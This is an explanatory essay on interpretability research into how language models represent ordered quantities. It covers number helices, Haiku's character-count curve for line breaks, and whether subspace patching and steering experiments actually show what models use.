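Suppose the numbers from 0 to 99 are equally common. Knowing whether a number is even doesn't help predict its remainder on division by 5, so periods 2 and 5 are independent and would count as separate features under the statistical test of Engels and colleagues. But the last digit determines both, so the period-10 circle shares 1 bit of information with period 2 and 2.32 bits with period 5. The period-100 circle and the line each determine the whole number. The circles and the line therefore can't be split into two independent groups, so under a strict reading of the test, the helix is one eight-dimensional feature.

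However, if noise blurs the period-100 circle and the line by about ten numbers, they carry almost no information about the last digit. The helix then splits into two nearly independent parts, one for the last digit (periods 2, 5 and 10) and one for the rough size. Zhou and colleagues found a similar split between short and long waves.

The helix divides further under the computational definition that Engels and colleagues considered, which treats parts as separate if the model can process them separately. If the model scores answers by adding one term per period, as in the example with 95, it can process each circle separately. Even a single circle would split in an ideal clock, because the clock's formula is linear in the two coordinates of a once b is fixed.

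The neurons in Llama 3.1 8B suggest a more useful division. Both coordinates of a circle belong to the same cluster of neurons, while each period has its own cluster and a subspace perpendicular to the others. The natural units for adding are therefore the separate circles, with a single direction for odd and even. Feucht and colleagues did not study how later layers turn the sum into a month, but that step has to use more than the short periods, because 4 (April) and 14 (February) have the same position at periods 2, 5 and 10. The natural unit for reading out an answer may therefore be larger than the unit for adding.

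## How does a language model count the characters in a line?

Language models track some quantities that aren't written in the text, such as the number of characters since the last line break. Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict a line break whenever the next word would not fit. The model receives the text only as a sequence of tokens of varying length. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains much of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

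One prompt has lines of at most 50 characters and stops after "element with atomic number 13, also called". These words take up 42 characters. A space and "aluminum" would bring the line to 51, so the model should break it. If the text described element 50, a space and "tin" would bring the line to 46, so the word fits. To choose correctly, the model needs the count so far (42), the line width (50), the space left (8) and the length of the next word with its space (9). No token gives the width. The model can infer from each earlier line only that its last word fit and the next word did not.

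For systematic tests, the researchers removed all line breaks from a collection of prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of five. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

### A curve in six dimensions

The researchers averaged Haiku's layer 2 activations over all tokens at each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components account for 95% of the variance among these 150 averages, so the count's manifold is a curve that lies mostly in a six-dimensional subspace. In the first three components the curve twists like a helix, and in the next three it twists in a more complicated way.

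A linear probe would not have revealed the helix. Linear regression only needs a direction along which the count rises steadily, and the helix's axis is one. Regression therefore predicts the count from the activations after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, which makes the count look as if it lay along a single direction.

The researchers looked for latents that represent the count using a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but covers several layers at once. Of its 10 million latents, ten together cover the curve, each active over a different range of counts. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and for most counts two are active together. The researchers compare these latents to place cells in the brain's hippocampus. Bhalla and colleagues explain that each place cell fires in one region of space, and the combination of active cells encodes where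 the animal is. The latents' ranges get wider as the count grows, so the count is represented less precisely towards the end of a long line. Even so, the ten latents closely reproduce the curve of 150 points, with slight kinks near the latents' own directions.

Crosscoders of three sizes divided the curve into very similar ranges. Michaud and colleagues worried that a larger dictionary would use ever more latents to tile the same manifold, and this result is evidence against that, at least for this manifold. However, some latents did split by line width. Of three latents that cover roughly 20 to 45 characters, one is active at all widths, one mainly in wide lines and one mainly near the end of a line.

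The researchers then tested whether Haiku uses the subspace. Erasing it in a single early layer made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also changed the count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt by replacing the activation a with

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ_c is the average activation at count c. They did this in three neighbouring early layers and on the last two tokens, keeping the count at "also" six below the count at "called". Making the change only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. With c at 38, for example, "aluminum" would end at character 47 and fit.

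The six principal components might not represent only the character count, because other features could share them in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues think this is less of a concern here because nearly every token has a count, which leaves little room for other features. Erasing the subspace mainly harmed line-break prediction, which supports their view.

### Why does the curve ripple?

If a model represented the count along a straight line, with equal gaps between neighbours, the vector for 150 would be about 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers also rescale activations to a standard length before each layer uses them, which preserves mainly their direction. The directions from the origin to points on a straight line span at most 180°, however long the line is. For 150 counts, that is an average of at most about 1.2° per step, so a little noise would make neighbouring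 counts hard to tell apart.

Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would separate them well but take 150 dimensions. It would also make 42 no more similar to 43 than to 140, so a small error in the count would produce a completely different vector. A better representation would give nearby counts similar vectors and distant counts unrelated ones, in as few dimensions as possible.

For a small example, take 12 counts arranged in a loop, so that there are no ends to worry about. Suppose we want neighbours to have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and all other pairs to have a similarity of zero. This takes 11 dimensions. The closest approximation in five dimensions keeps a constant and the waves that go round the loop once and twice, like the waves behind the circle of months. For two counts j steps apart, the similarity is then proportional to

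2 + 3.73 cos(30° j) + 3 cos(60° j)

After rescaling the vectors to length one, we can compare the result with the target and with a flat circle:

| Steps apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target (11 dimensions) | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approximation (5 dimensions) | 1 | 0.77 | 0.27 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Flat circle (2 dimensions) | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.87 | −1 |

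The five-dimensional curve separates neighbouring counts better than the flat circle does, and it keeps the similarity between distant counts closer to zero. But as counts get further apart, their similarity falls below zero and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, and they found it in Haiku's average activations, in probes for the count and in the directions of the ten latents. A curve with these similarities ripples through the extra dimensions.

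In a simulation, the researchers placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and made each attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel all the others. The points settled into the same pattern, a rippled curve with ringing. The paper calls the ripples optimal in the sense that they are the best solution if the network needs roughly this pattern of similarities. In Haiku, the peak around each count gets narrower and the ringing gets stronger from layer 0 to layer 3, which fits this argument. These results support Olah's suspicion that manifolds bend to separate neighbouring values.

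Another advantage of regular waves is that a single linear map can move the whole curve along itself. In the example, adding one to every count rotates the plane of the first wave by 30° and the plane of the second by 60°. Most curves that bend this much have no such map. In Haiku, waves of this kind explain at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, even though they don't account for the widening ranges.

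### Adding up token lengths

The vectors that enter Haiku's first layer already encode each token's length. The average vectors for tokens of each length, from 1 to 14 characters, form a rough circle with a ripple. The model must then add up the lengths of all tokens since the last line break. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention heads affect the count about four times as much as MLPs do, so they concentrated on the heads.

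An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the current and earlier tokens, with weights that sum to one. A very simple counter would give each token since the line break a small weight α and give the line break the remaining weight, 1 − αj after j tokens. If the line break contributes nothing and each token contributes a fixed vector multiplied by its character count, the output is proportional to the number of characters since the line break. But this works only for lines of up to 1/α tokens, and the output moves along a straight line.

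Haiku divides the work among several heads. At the start of a line, each head in the first layer attends only to the line break, and after some number of tokens it spreads its attention over the most recent ones. One head makes this switch after about four tokens and then covers roughly the last four to eight. Tokens have about four characters on average, so while the head attends to the line break, its output stands for about 16 characters. Once the line break has dropped out of an eight-token window, the output stands for about (4 + 8) × 4 = 48 characters. The head also adjusts its estimate up or down when the tokens in its window are longer or shorter than average.

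Each of these heads writes almost along a single direction. They switch at different points in the line, so the sum of their outputs changes direction along the line and produces the curve. The five most important heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Adding the second layer's heads, which refine the first layer's estimate, brings the total to 11 heads and raises the R² to 0.97.

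Haiku seems to measure the line width in a similar way, by counting the characters between one line break and the next, though it uses partly different heads. It stores the result at the line break's token. The researchers did not find out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. It could take the longest or average the most recent ones.

### Rotating one curve against another

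The model represents the character count at the current token and the line width at an earlier line break, so an attention head has to compare them. How much a head attends to an earlier token depends on the dot product of a query vector computed from the current token and a key vector computed from the earlier one.

Suppose both quantities lay on a flat circle, with an angle φ per character. If the head rotates the count i forward by ε characters and compares it with the width k, the dot product is

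cos((k − i − ε)φ)

The dot product is largest when ε characters are left, whatever the width. If both quantities lay on a straight line, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which grows with both numbers and does not peak where they match. The rotation works like the clock algorithm for addition, but subtracts instead, and the attention score performs the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J.

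Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for every character count and every line width, and compared their directions. In the residual stream, the direction for a count is most similar to the direction for the same width, but their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. After one attention head, which they call a boundary head, applies its query and key maps, the direction for each count aligns almost perfectly with the direction for a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no pattern. The boundary head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

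One such head is not enough, because its output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku has sets of about three boundary heads with different offsets. In one set, the first head's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters are left, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Their outputs add up to a curve along which the values for the space left are evenly spaced, and two dimensions hold 92% of its variance. This curve needs fewer dimensions than the one for the character count, probably because it covers a smaller range. Erasing the two-dimensional subspace again worsened predictions mostly at line breaks, and changing the space left in the "aluminum" prompt changed the prediction.

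### Eight characters left, nine needed

About 90% of the way through the model, the number of characters left in the line of text and the length of the next token are represented along two gently curved lines in perpendicular subspaces. If those lines were straight, adding the vector for i characters left to the vector for a token of length j would give a point on a square grid, and the diagonal i = j would separate the tokens that fit from those that don't. "Aluminum" needs 9 characters when only 8 are left, so it falls on the side that calls for a line break.

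The real curves bend a little, but a flat boundary in three dimensions still separates the two cases. When Gurnee and colleagues applied this boundary to individual tokens in real text, it achieved an AUC of 0.91, which means a random position before a line break scored higher than a random position elsewhere 91% of the time. Some errors occur because Haiku predicts the next word incorrectly.

This step is the least complete part of the account. It uses the length of one token, but many words consist of several tokens. Haiku also does not simply shift the probability of every word that is too long to fit onto the line break. When the researchers removed the line breaks from a prompt, the model's predictions for the next word differed considerably from those at the end of a line.

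The account did lead to a successful prediction. Some of the counting heads also attend to the characters "@@", which separate sections in files that list changes to code, where a count might reasonably restart. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt diverted these heads' attention and made the line break, which originally had a probability of 0.79, less likely. The researchers then tested 180 pairs of characters. Most lowered the probability only moderately, but a few, nearly all related to code, lowered it a lot. Pairs that diverted more of the heads' attention also tended to lower the probability more.

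### Does the curve appear in open models?

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same curve in models whose weights are public. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a line break where one was due. They also fitted a linear probe for the count at every layer. For five models, T-Tech, where both researchers work, gives these results:

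| Model | Correct breaks | Best probe R² | Layer | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.74 | 3 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 (all sizes for breaks) | 12.3–19.7% | 0.36 | 6 | 78.8% |

The largest GPT-2 did far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m, so size alone does not explain the differences. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data does. The two Pythia models encode the character count about equally well, but the larger one predicts line breaks much more reliably. As with GPT-2's calendar circles, a clear representation does not guarantee that the model can do the task.

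The stronger models do have smooth curves ordered by count, but three components hold most of the variance, compared with six in Haiku, and the best layers come later. The choice of text could explain some of this difference. When every line is 150 characters wide, the count also determines the space left, so the two cannot be separated using the probe or the averages. In Haiku, the space left appears only after the boundary heads have acted, and its curve is simpler. The probe results are also purely correlational, and Sinii and Balagansky did not intervene on the curves.

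They also found SAE latents that tile the count in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B. One Llama latent is most active near character 62. Automatic labels, which a language model writes based on texts that activate a latent, often didn't show that these latents track position. When Gurnee and colleagues read such texts themselves, they too saw dozens of latents related to line breaks, but could tell them apart only after measuring their activity on text with known character counts and line widths.

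Hickok, Al Dalahmah and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Detection for High-Dimensional Point Clouds*, avoided the problem of a single width by using the original 28 widths. They averaged the layer 4 activations of Pythia-2.8B and Llama 3.1 8B for every combination of count and width, which gave about 2,300 points per model, and treated these points as a surface with two coordinates. Their edge-finding method correctly identified the starts and ends of lines and the narrowest and widest texts. So these models' activations seem to vary with the width as well as the count, which fits the latents in Haiku that split by width. But the researchers set one version of their method to assume two dimensions, and they did not test whether the models use the surface to break lines.

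It is less clear whether models represent other ordered quantities this way. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) studies brackets, indentation, tables and the size of numbers in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. For the depth of nested brackets, one principal component explained over 90% of the variance among the averages. Bassi and Tomar describe this as replicating the character-count curve, but I don't find this convincing, because Haiku's curve needs six components. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction and only depth 0 stood apart, so the component may mostly separate "no brackets" from "some brackets".

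Indentation is a closer match. Its averages needed two or three components, and some heads in Qwen3-4B strongly rearranged the distances between levels while keeping the levels in order, though heads in the Gemma models rearranged them much less. Number size, measured in digits, needed four or five components and showed no clear order. In every task, replacing the top three directions reduced a probe's accuracy far more than replacing random ones, but Bassi and Tomar point out that this does not test the model's behaviour. They also measured only how a head transforms one curve, so they did not test the alignment of one curve with another, which is the step that matters most in Haiku.

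## What does an intervention on a subspace prove?

Much of the evidence that language models use the weekday circle, the number helix and the character-count curve comes from replacing or erasing part of an activation. But the output can change as predicted even when the model does not normally use that part.

### Swapping one subspace between two inputs

Subspace patching takes two inputs, a base and a source. It replaces the part of the base's activation that lies in a chosen subspace with the same part of the source's activation, and the model then continues as usual. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, P = VVᵀ is the projection on it, and the patched activation is

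x_base + P(x_source − x_base)

For a single direction v of length one, this becomes

x_base + (v·x_source − v·x_base) v

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a method for learning a suitable subspace. The researcher first proposes an algorithm that the network might follow and picks one of the algorithm's intermediate variables. In one task, a small network receives two pairs of objects and determines whether the pairs agree, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The variable could be whether the objects in the first pair match.

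Suppose the base is A A B C and the source is D E F F. In each, only one pair matches, so both answers are "no". If we copy the source's value of the variable into the base, neither pair matches and the answer should become "yes". DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and learns a rotation of the activation space, adjusting it until swapping the first few rotated coordinates gives the algorithm's answer for many base-source pairs. The interchange accuracy is the share of new base-source pairs for which the swap gives that answer.

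DAS can only test variables that someone has thought of. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where".

### A change through an entry that is always zero

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. Their simplest example is a network that turns a number x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, so its output is x. The first entry doesn't affect the output and the second is always zero, so x reaches the output only through the third.

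Now patch from x′ into x along (1, 1, 0), which has to be divided by √2 to have length one. The projections are x′/√2 and x/√2, so the patch adds (x′ − x)/2 to each of the first two entries:

((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

The output is 2(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′, as if the input had been x′, although the third entry still holds x. The patch copies the difference between the inputs from the first entry into the second, which does affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant.

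With x = 1 and x′ = 5, patching along different directions gives:

| Direction | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (0, 2, 1) | (1, 1.6, 1.8) | 5 |
| (1, 0, 1) | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Of the patches that change the output, only the last produces a state that the network could reach on its own. Patching the whole plane of the first two entries gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, even though patching just one direction in that plane changes the output completely.

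### The same effect in GPT-2

The middle of an MLP is a likely place for this to happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 numbers and then reduces them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the larger space have no effect on anything that follows.

Makelov and colleagues looked for where a model represents the position of the repeated name in sentences about Mary and John. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use it. The layer 8 MLP lies between them, but earlier work on the circuit had found that it contributes little. They used DAS to learn one direction inside this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much patching along each direction reduced the correct name's lead in score over the other name, where a reduction above 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average.

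| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction from DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

For the residual stream, "unread" means unread by the three heads that mainly use this information, because later components together read every dimension. The MLP direction behaves like (1, 1, 0), since removing the part that nothing reads or patching the whole MLP eliminates most of its effect. The residual stream direction passes both checks and has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which those three heads' attention is most sensitive.

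Using more dimensions does not solve the problem. A 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP had an effect of 62%, which fell to 17% when the researchers separated the read and unread parts. They also ran DAS on an MLP with random weights and found a direction with a larger effect than the original one, so the direction depends more on the MLP's position in the network than on what the MLP has learned.

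In GPT2-XL, they learned a direction for each pair of facts, and patching it could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This effect also disappeared when they removed the unread part of the direction. They showed that a popular method for editing facts, which changes an MLP's output weights, is nearly equivalent to a closely related intervention in layers 20 to 35. This could explain why such edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact, as Hase and colleagues had reported.

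### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call these results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and regard the results as facts about distributed representations. The small network's output can also be written as x − x + x, with terms from the directions (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), respectively. The first two terms normally cancel, but a patch along (1, 1, 0) changes only the first. This description is mathematically as good as the original.

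Makelov and colleagues had considered this possibility and thought it unlikely for real models, because nearly every MLP between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it would have to contain two strong signals that cancel. The result with random weights also counts against this possibility. But they admit that rotating the small network's hidden state makes (1, 1, 0) look like the ordinary path. Even the check with a larger subspace depends on which directions we add, since patching (0, 0, 1) together with (1, −1, 0) also leaves the output at 1. Their argument therefore assumes that MLPs and attention heads are real units whose activations we should not mix.

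Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the unread part is a poor check because it would reject even (0, 0, 1). They split this direction into an unread part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a read part (0, 0.4, 0.2), and calculate that patching along the read part keeps only 20% of the effect. However, the patching formula needs a vector of length one, and the read part has a length of 0.45. Once the read part is rescaled, patching along it has the full effect, as the row for (0, 2, 1) in the table shows. The check does fail in this network, but because it accepts the misleading direction (1, 1, 0). The network reads only one direction, so removing the unread part of (1, 1, 0) also leaves (0, 2, 1). In GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions, the check can distinguish between directions.

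Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They consider the search for an MLP direction a failure because the direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream direction. They add that lowering the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as an effect of about 50%, because it halves that name's lead over the other. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components carry the signal, so one component that removes half of the lead matters even if it rarely changes the answer. In the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair, so it only had to make the model return the source's answer. This criticism does not apply to the experiment on names, which tested the direction on new names, objects and sentence templates.

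The two groups agree on the main measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they measured an interchange accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The groups disagree about what to call the MLP direction, but neither group's results support using it to explain how GPT-2 normally completes the sentence.

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream and adding checks that do not rely on the final output. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) later described DAS as including a separate subspace for activity that has no effect on behaviour. If that subspace held every unread direction, the learned variable could not use any of them. Training on outputs alone does not guarantee this. The MLP direction, for example, had an unread part of length 0.65 and a read part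 of length 0.75.

### When the map does the computing

DAS uses an alignment map to turn an activation into the coordinates to swap, and allows this map to be only a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allow any reversible function. They prove that any network that solves a task then matches *any* algorithm for that task perfectly, under four further assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, no layer may lose information about the input, each possible output must be reachable from some activation at every layer, and the network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

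Roughly, each input can still be recovered from its activation, so a flexible map can compute the variable on its own instead of finding it in the network. After the swap, the map can output an activation that leads to the required answer, because such an activation always exists.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. They used reversible neural networks as maps and tested whether Pythia language models represent the order of the names in sentences like those about Mary and John. The maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on new examples even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the task with two pairs of objects, rotations had worked less well in the third layer than in the first. Flexible maps worked equally well in both layers, so their accuracy doesn't show where the network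 stores the variable.

To avoid this, we must assume something about how the network encodes information before we look for a match. The usual assumption is that each variable lies in a linear subspace, which limits the map to a rotation. The weekday circle satisfies this assumption because we can rotate the activations and then swap the whole plane containing the circle. Sutter and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues as evidence of non-linear encoding, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes the same features as multidimensional and linear. It reports no known case of a non-linearly represented causal variable in a pretrained large language model, although the onion code of Csordás and colleagues is an example in small recurrent networks.

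The linear assumption is not enough by itself, since DAS found the misleading MLP direction with a rotation.

### Is the subspace sufficient, and is it necessary?

A successful patch may seem to support any of four claims, which require different experiments to test: the subspace is sufficient to set the model's answer, it is necessary for that answer, the model uses its coordinates jointly, or no smaller subspace would be sufficient.

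To test whether a subspace is sufficient, we can patch only that subspace, on prompts not used to find it, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. The answer should change about as often as when we patch the whole activation. Some prompt pairs should have an expected answer that differs from both original answers, as in the four-object example, so that copying the source's answer does not count as success. The circular probe for weekdays tested a weaker claim, because it replaced the rest of the activation with an average. After the sufficiency test, removing unread directions and patching the whole component would help rule out a dormant path.

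For necessity, we can do the reverse and patch everything *except* the subspace:

x_source + P(x_base − x_source)

If the model depends on the subspace, it should still give the base's answer. Another option is to erase the subspace and check that the damage is specific to the task. When Gurnee and colleagues erased the character count, they mostly harmed the prediction of line breaks. A lack of damage proves little, because other components can take over when one fails.

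The direction (1, 1, 0) passes both the sufficiency and necessity tests. Patching everything except this direction from the run on input 5 into the run on input 1 gives (3, −2, 5), and the output stays at 1. Erasing the direction gives (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output is zero for every input x. But erasing the whole plane of the first two entries leaves the output unchanged. Tests of sufficiency and necessity therefore need to include larger subspaces within the same component.

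### Moving along the curve and across it

Patching between real inputs tests only the feature values that occur in those inputs. To test whether the model follows the shape of a feature, we can also move an activation gradually along the feature's curve and compare the effects with those of moving it along a straight path between the same endpoints.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied steering in Llama 3.1 8B using questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer, reduced them to 64 principal components and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities, then steered the activation through 50 points between each pair of answers.

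Along the activation curve, probability moved from Tuesday to Wednesday, Thursday and Friday in turn. On the straight path, it tended to jump between non-neighbouring answers, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single nearby answer. For weekdays, the outputs' total distance from the curve of normal outputs was 0.34 along the activation curve and 0.93 on the straight path. Over the four tasks, outputs on the straight path were on average 2.8 times as far from normal outputs as those along the activation curve.

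The jumps suggest that, at this layer, the model uses not only the angle but also the vector's length or dimensions outside the plane. If the days lie on a flat circle, a straight line from Tuesday to Friday passes through the angles for Wednesday and Thursday, though near the middle it is less than a quarter of the radius from the center. A model that used only the angle would therefore still output those days in order. If each day instead had its own perpendicular direction, points on the line would have components only for Tuesday and Friday.

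The researchers also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow their normal curve. The resulting paths resembled the activation curve more closely than a straight line did. For weekdays, the fit (R²) was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, it was only 0.47, compared with 0.24.

These experiments show that the model responds in an orderly way to positions along the curve, but they steer the final answer, not an intermediate variable. Wurgaft and colleagues leave steering intermediate variables to future work. To test whether the model adds days by moving around a circle, one could shift the *starting* day in an early layer and check whether the answer shifts by the same number of days for every duration.

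Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that positions on fitted manifolds could also answer the problem raised by Sutter and colleagues. They fit the curve to normal activations rather than to the desired outputs, which makes it harder for the map to do the computing. However, they have to supply labels and choose between a loop and an open curve. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) removes both requirements. Its method reliably reached the target answer on all four tasks of a similar benchmark, but it followed more natural paths than other methods only when there were relatively few possible answers.

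Moves off the curve are a useful control, because if they had the same effect as moves along it, there would be little evidence that the model uses the curve's shape. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), the model's predictions formed normal distributions with a standard deviation of 100. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 made the distribution much too wide by the time its mean reached 500, while steering along the curve kept it close to the intended shape. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that curved steering works better than straight steering on synthetic data when the manifold bends strongly.

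When an intervention moves an activation off the curve, a strange output shows how the model handles an unfamiliar state, which may have little to do with its normal computation. It can be hard to know which states are unfamiliar. Gupta and colleagues found that sentences in which the day was uncertain moved activations towards the centre of the weekday circle, so a curve fitted only to average activations may leave out states that occur.

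### Does the model read the coordinates jointly?

We can test whether a plane contains one feature or two by patching one axis at a time. Suppose Monday is at (1, 0) on the weekday circle and Wednesday is at (−0.22, 0.97). Patching only the first coordinate from Wednesday into Monday gives (−0.22, 0), which is near the centre, at an angle between Thursday's and Friday's. Patching only the second gives (1, 0.97), whose angle is closest to Tuesday's. If the plane held two separate features, some choice of axes would let each patch change one property and leave the other alone. We therefore have to try many rotations before concluding that the plane does not split.

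This shows whether an axis controls a property of its own, but not whether the model combines the coordinates in a non-linear way. For that, we can compare a later quantity s after patching neither coordinate, either one, or both:

s(both) − s(first) − s(second) + s(neither)

If the result is zero for all pairs of inputs, the two coordinates contribute separately to s. But if s is the model's score for a day, and the model computes that score by projecting the activation onto the day's ray, then s is a weighted sum of the two coordinates and the result is always zero, even for a perfect circle. A better choice of s would be the activity of neurons that use the day to calculate an answer.

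Wurgaft and colleagues give an example of a two-dimensional feature that does split. They placed unrelated words on a 5 × 5 grid and showed the model a long random walk between neighbouring words. The average activations formed a curved sheet. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the predicted vertical position but barely changed the horizontal one, and moving along the other coordinate did the opposite. Because the sheet is curved, these coordinates are not straight axes, so a test that allows only rotations and shifts might classify the feature as irreducible. A causal definition of irreducibility should probably allow curved coordinates, but only ones fitted to normal activations, since arbitrary ones would bring back the problem of flexible maps.

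### Would a smaller subspace do?

To show that a subspace is minimal, we have to search for smaller ones and find that they do worse on new prompts. Dropping one basis direction at a time is not enough, because a better subspace may lie at an angle to all of them. We can rerun DAS with fewer dimensions, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns how many dimensions it needs.

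The search has to test the same subspace on all pairs of values, which for weekdays means 42 ordered pairs. One direction is always enough to turn Monday into Thursday and back, because any two points lie on a line, but that direction will generally leave part of the old day in place for other pairs. A smaller subspace also has to pass the checks for a dormant path. Otherwise, a direction like (1, 1, 0) could make a feature seem simpler than it is.

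Even a subspace of the right size may contain parts that represent something more basic than the proposed variable. Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that perfectly matched a variable for whether one word entails another, but this subspace could be divided into parts that represented the identities of the two words. In the task with pairs of objects, however, the representation of equality could not be divided into representations of the individual objects.

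## What must an interpretation of a subspace specify?

An intervention can show that a model uses a subspace without showing what the subspace represents. For a single SAE latent, a short label such as "text in French" is mostly enough, because the latent has only one value and a larger value means more of the same thing. A block has several values, and the label "weekday" doesn't specify how they differ between Tuesday and Friday.

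### Why the coordinates need an outside reference

Fel and colleagues point out that a block's axes can be rotated without changing its contribution to the activation, so no coordinate is privileged over its rotated counterpart. Suppose a two-dimensional block puts Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). Turning the axes clockwise by 30° changes these coordinates to (0.87, 0.5) and (0.15, 0.99). A researcher who had named the first coordinate "Monday" would have to rename it, even though the model and the reconstruction are unchanged.

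The distance between the two days is 0.87 with either set of axes. Rotation doesn't change distances or angles, but even a complete list of them would not determine which point represents which day. A regular heptagon looks the same after one seventh of a turn and after a reflection, so there are 14 ways to assign the days to its corners that give the same distances. To find out which corner is Monday, we have to look outside the block, at the inputs that produce each point or at what the rest of the model does with it.

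Where we measure the distances also matters. In the Vanilla BSF and in SASA, the directions within a block need not be perpendicular, so equal steps in the block's coordinates can produce unequal steps in the activation. It is safer to compare the contributions D_g z_g, which are vectors in the model's activation space.

### The weekday circle, item by item

A full interpretation of a subspace specifies when the subspace is active, which of its points occur, how points correspond to values, which distances and directions matter, which components write to it and read from it, and what happens between and beyond the observed points. The weekday circle is one of the best-studied examples, but the answers for it are incomplete and come from several models.

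An interpretation must specify when the subspace is active. The weekday circle is active on tokens that name a weekday and, in Mistral 7B, on "weekend". Dalili and Mahdavi chose their weekday block in that model by comparing 150 examples of each weekday name with 20,000 other tokens. This comparison measures how well the block separates weekday names from ordinary text, but it doesn't show whether the block is also active when a text only implies a day, as "the day before Tuesday" implies Monday.

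An interpretation must specify which points in the subspace occur. In Llama-3.1-8B, activations for days of the week gather near the corners of a slightly uneven heptagon and move inwards when a sentence leaves the day uncertain. Most of the circle between the corners seems empty, so "circle" describes how the points are arranged better than it describes which points occur.

An interpretation must specify what positions in the subspace represent. In the plane for days of the week, the angle gives the day, and the interventions by Engels and colleagues in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B support this for all seven days. This correspondence holds for a particular layer. A probe fitted in Mistral's layer 8 failed in layer 6, while the plane from the SAE worked in both. The interpretation must also specify what the radius represents, which is probably the strength of the feature or the model's confidence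 in the day.

An interpretation must specify whether the model uses the distances and directions in the subspace. Neighbouring days of the week are closest together, but it is unclear whether the model uses this. Word statistics alone could produce the order, and Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months by adding ordinary numbers. The angle also does not explain everything in late layers, where steering in a straight line between two days made the predictions jump.

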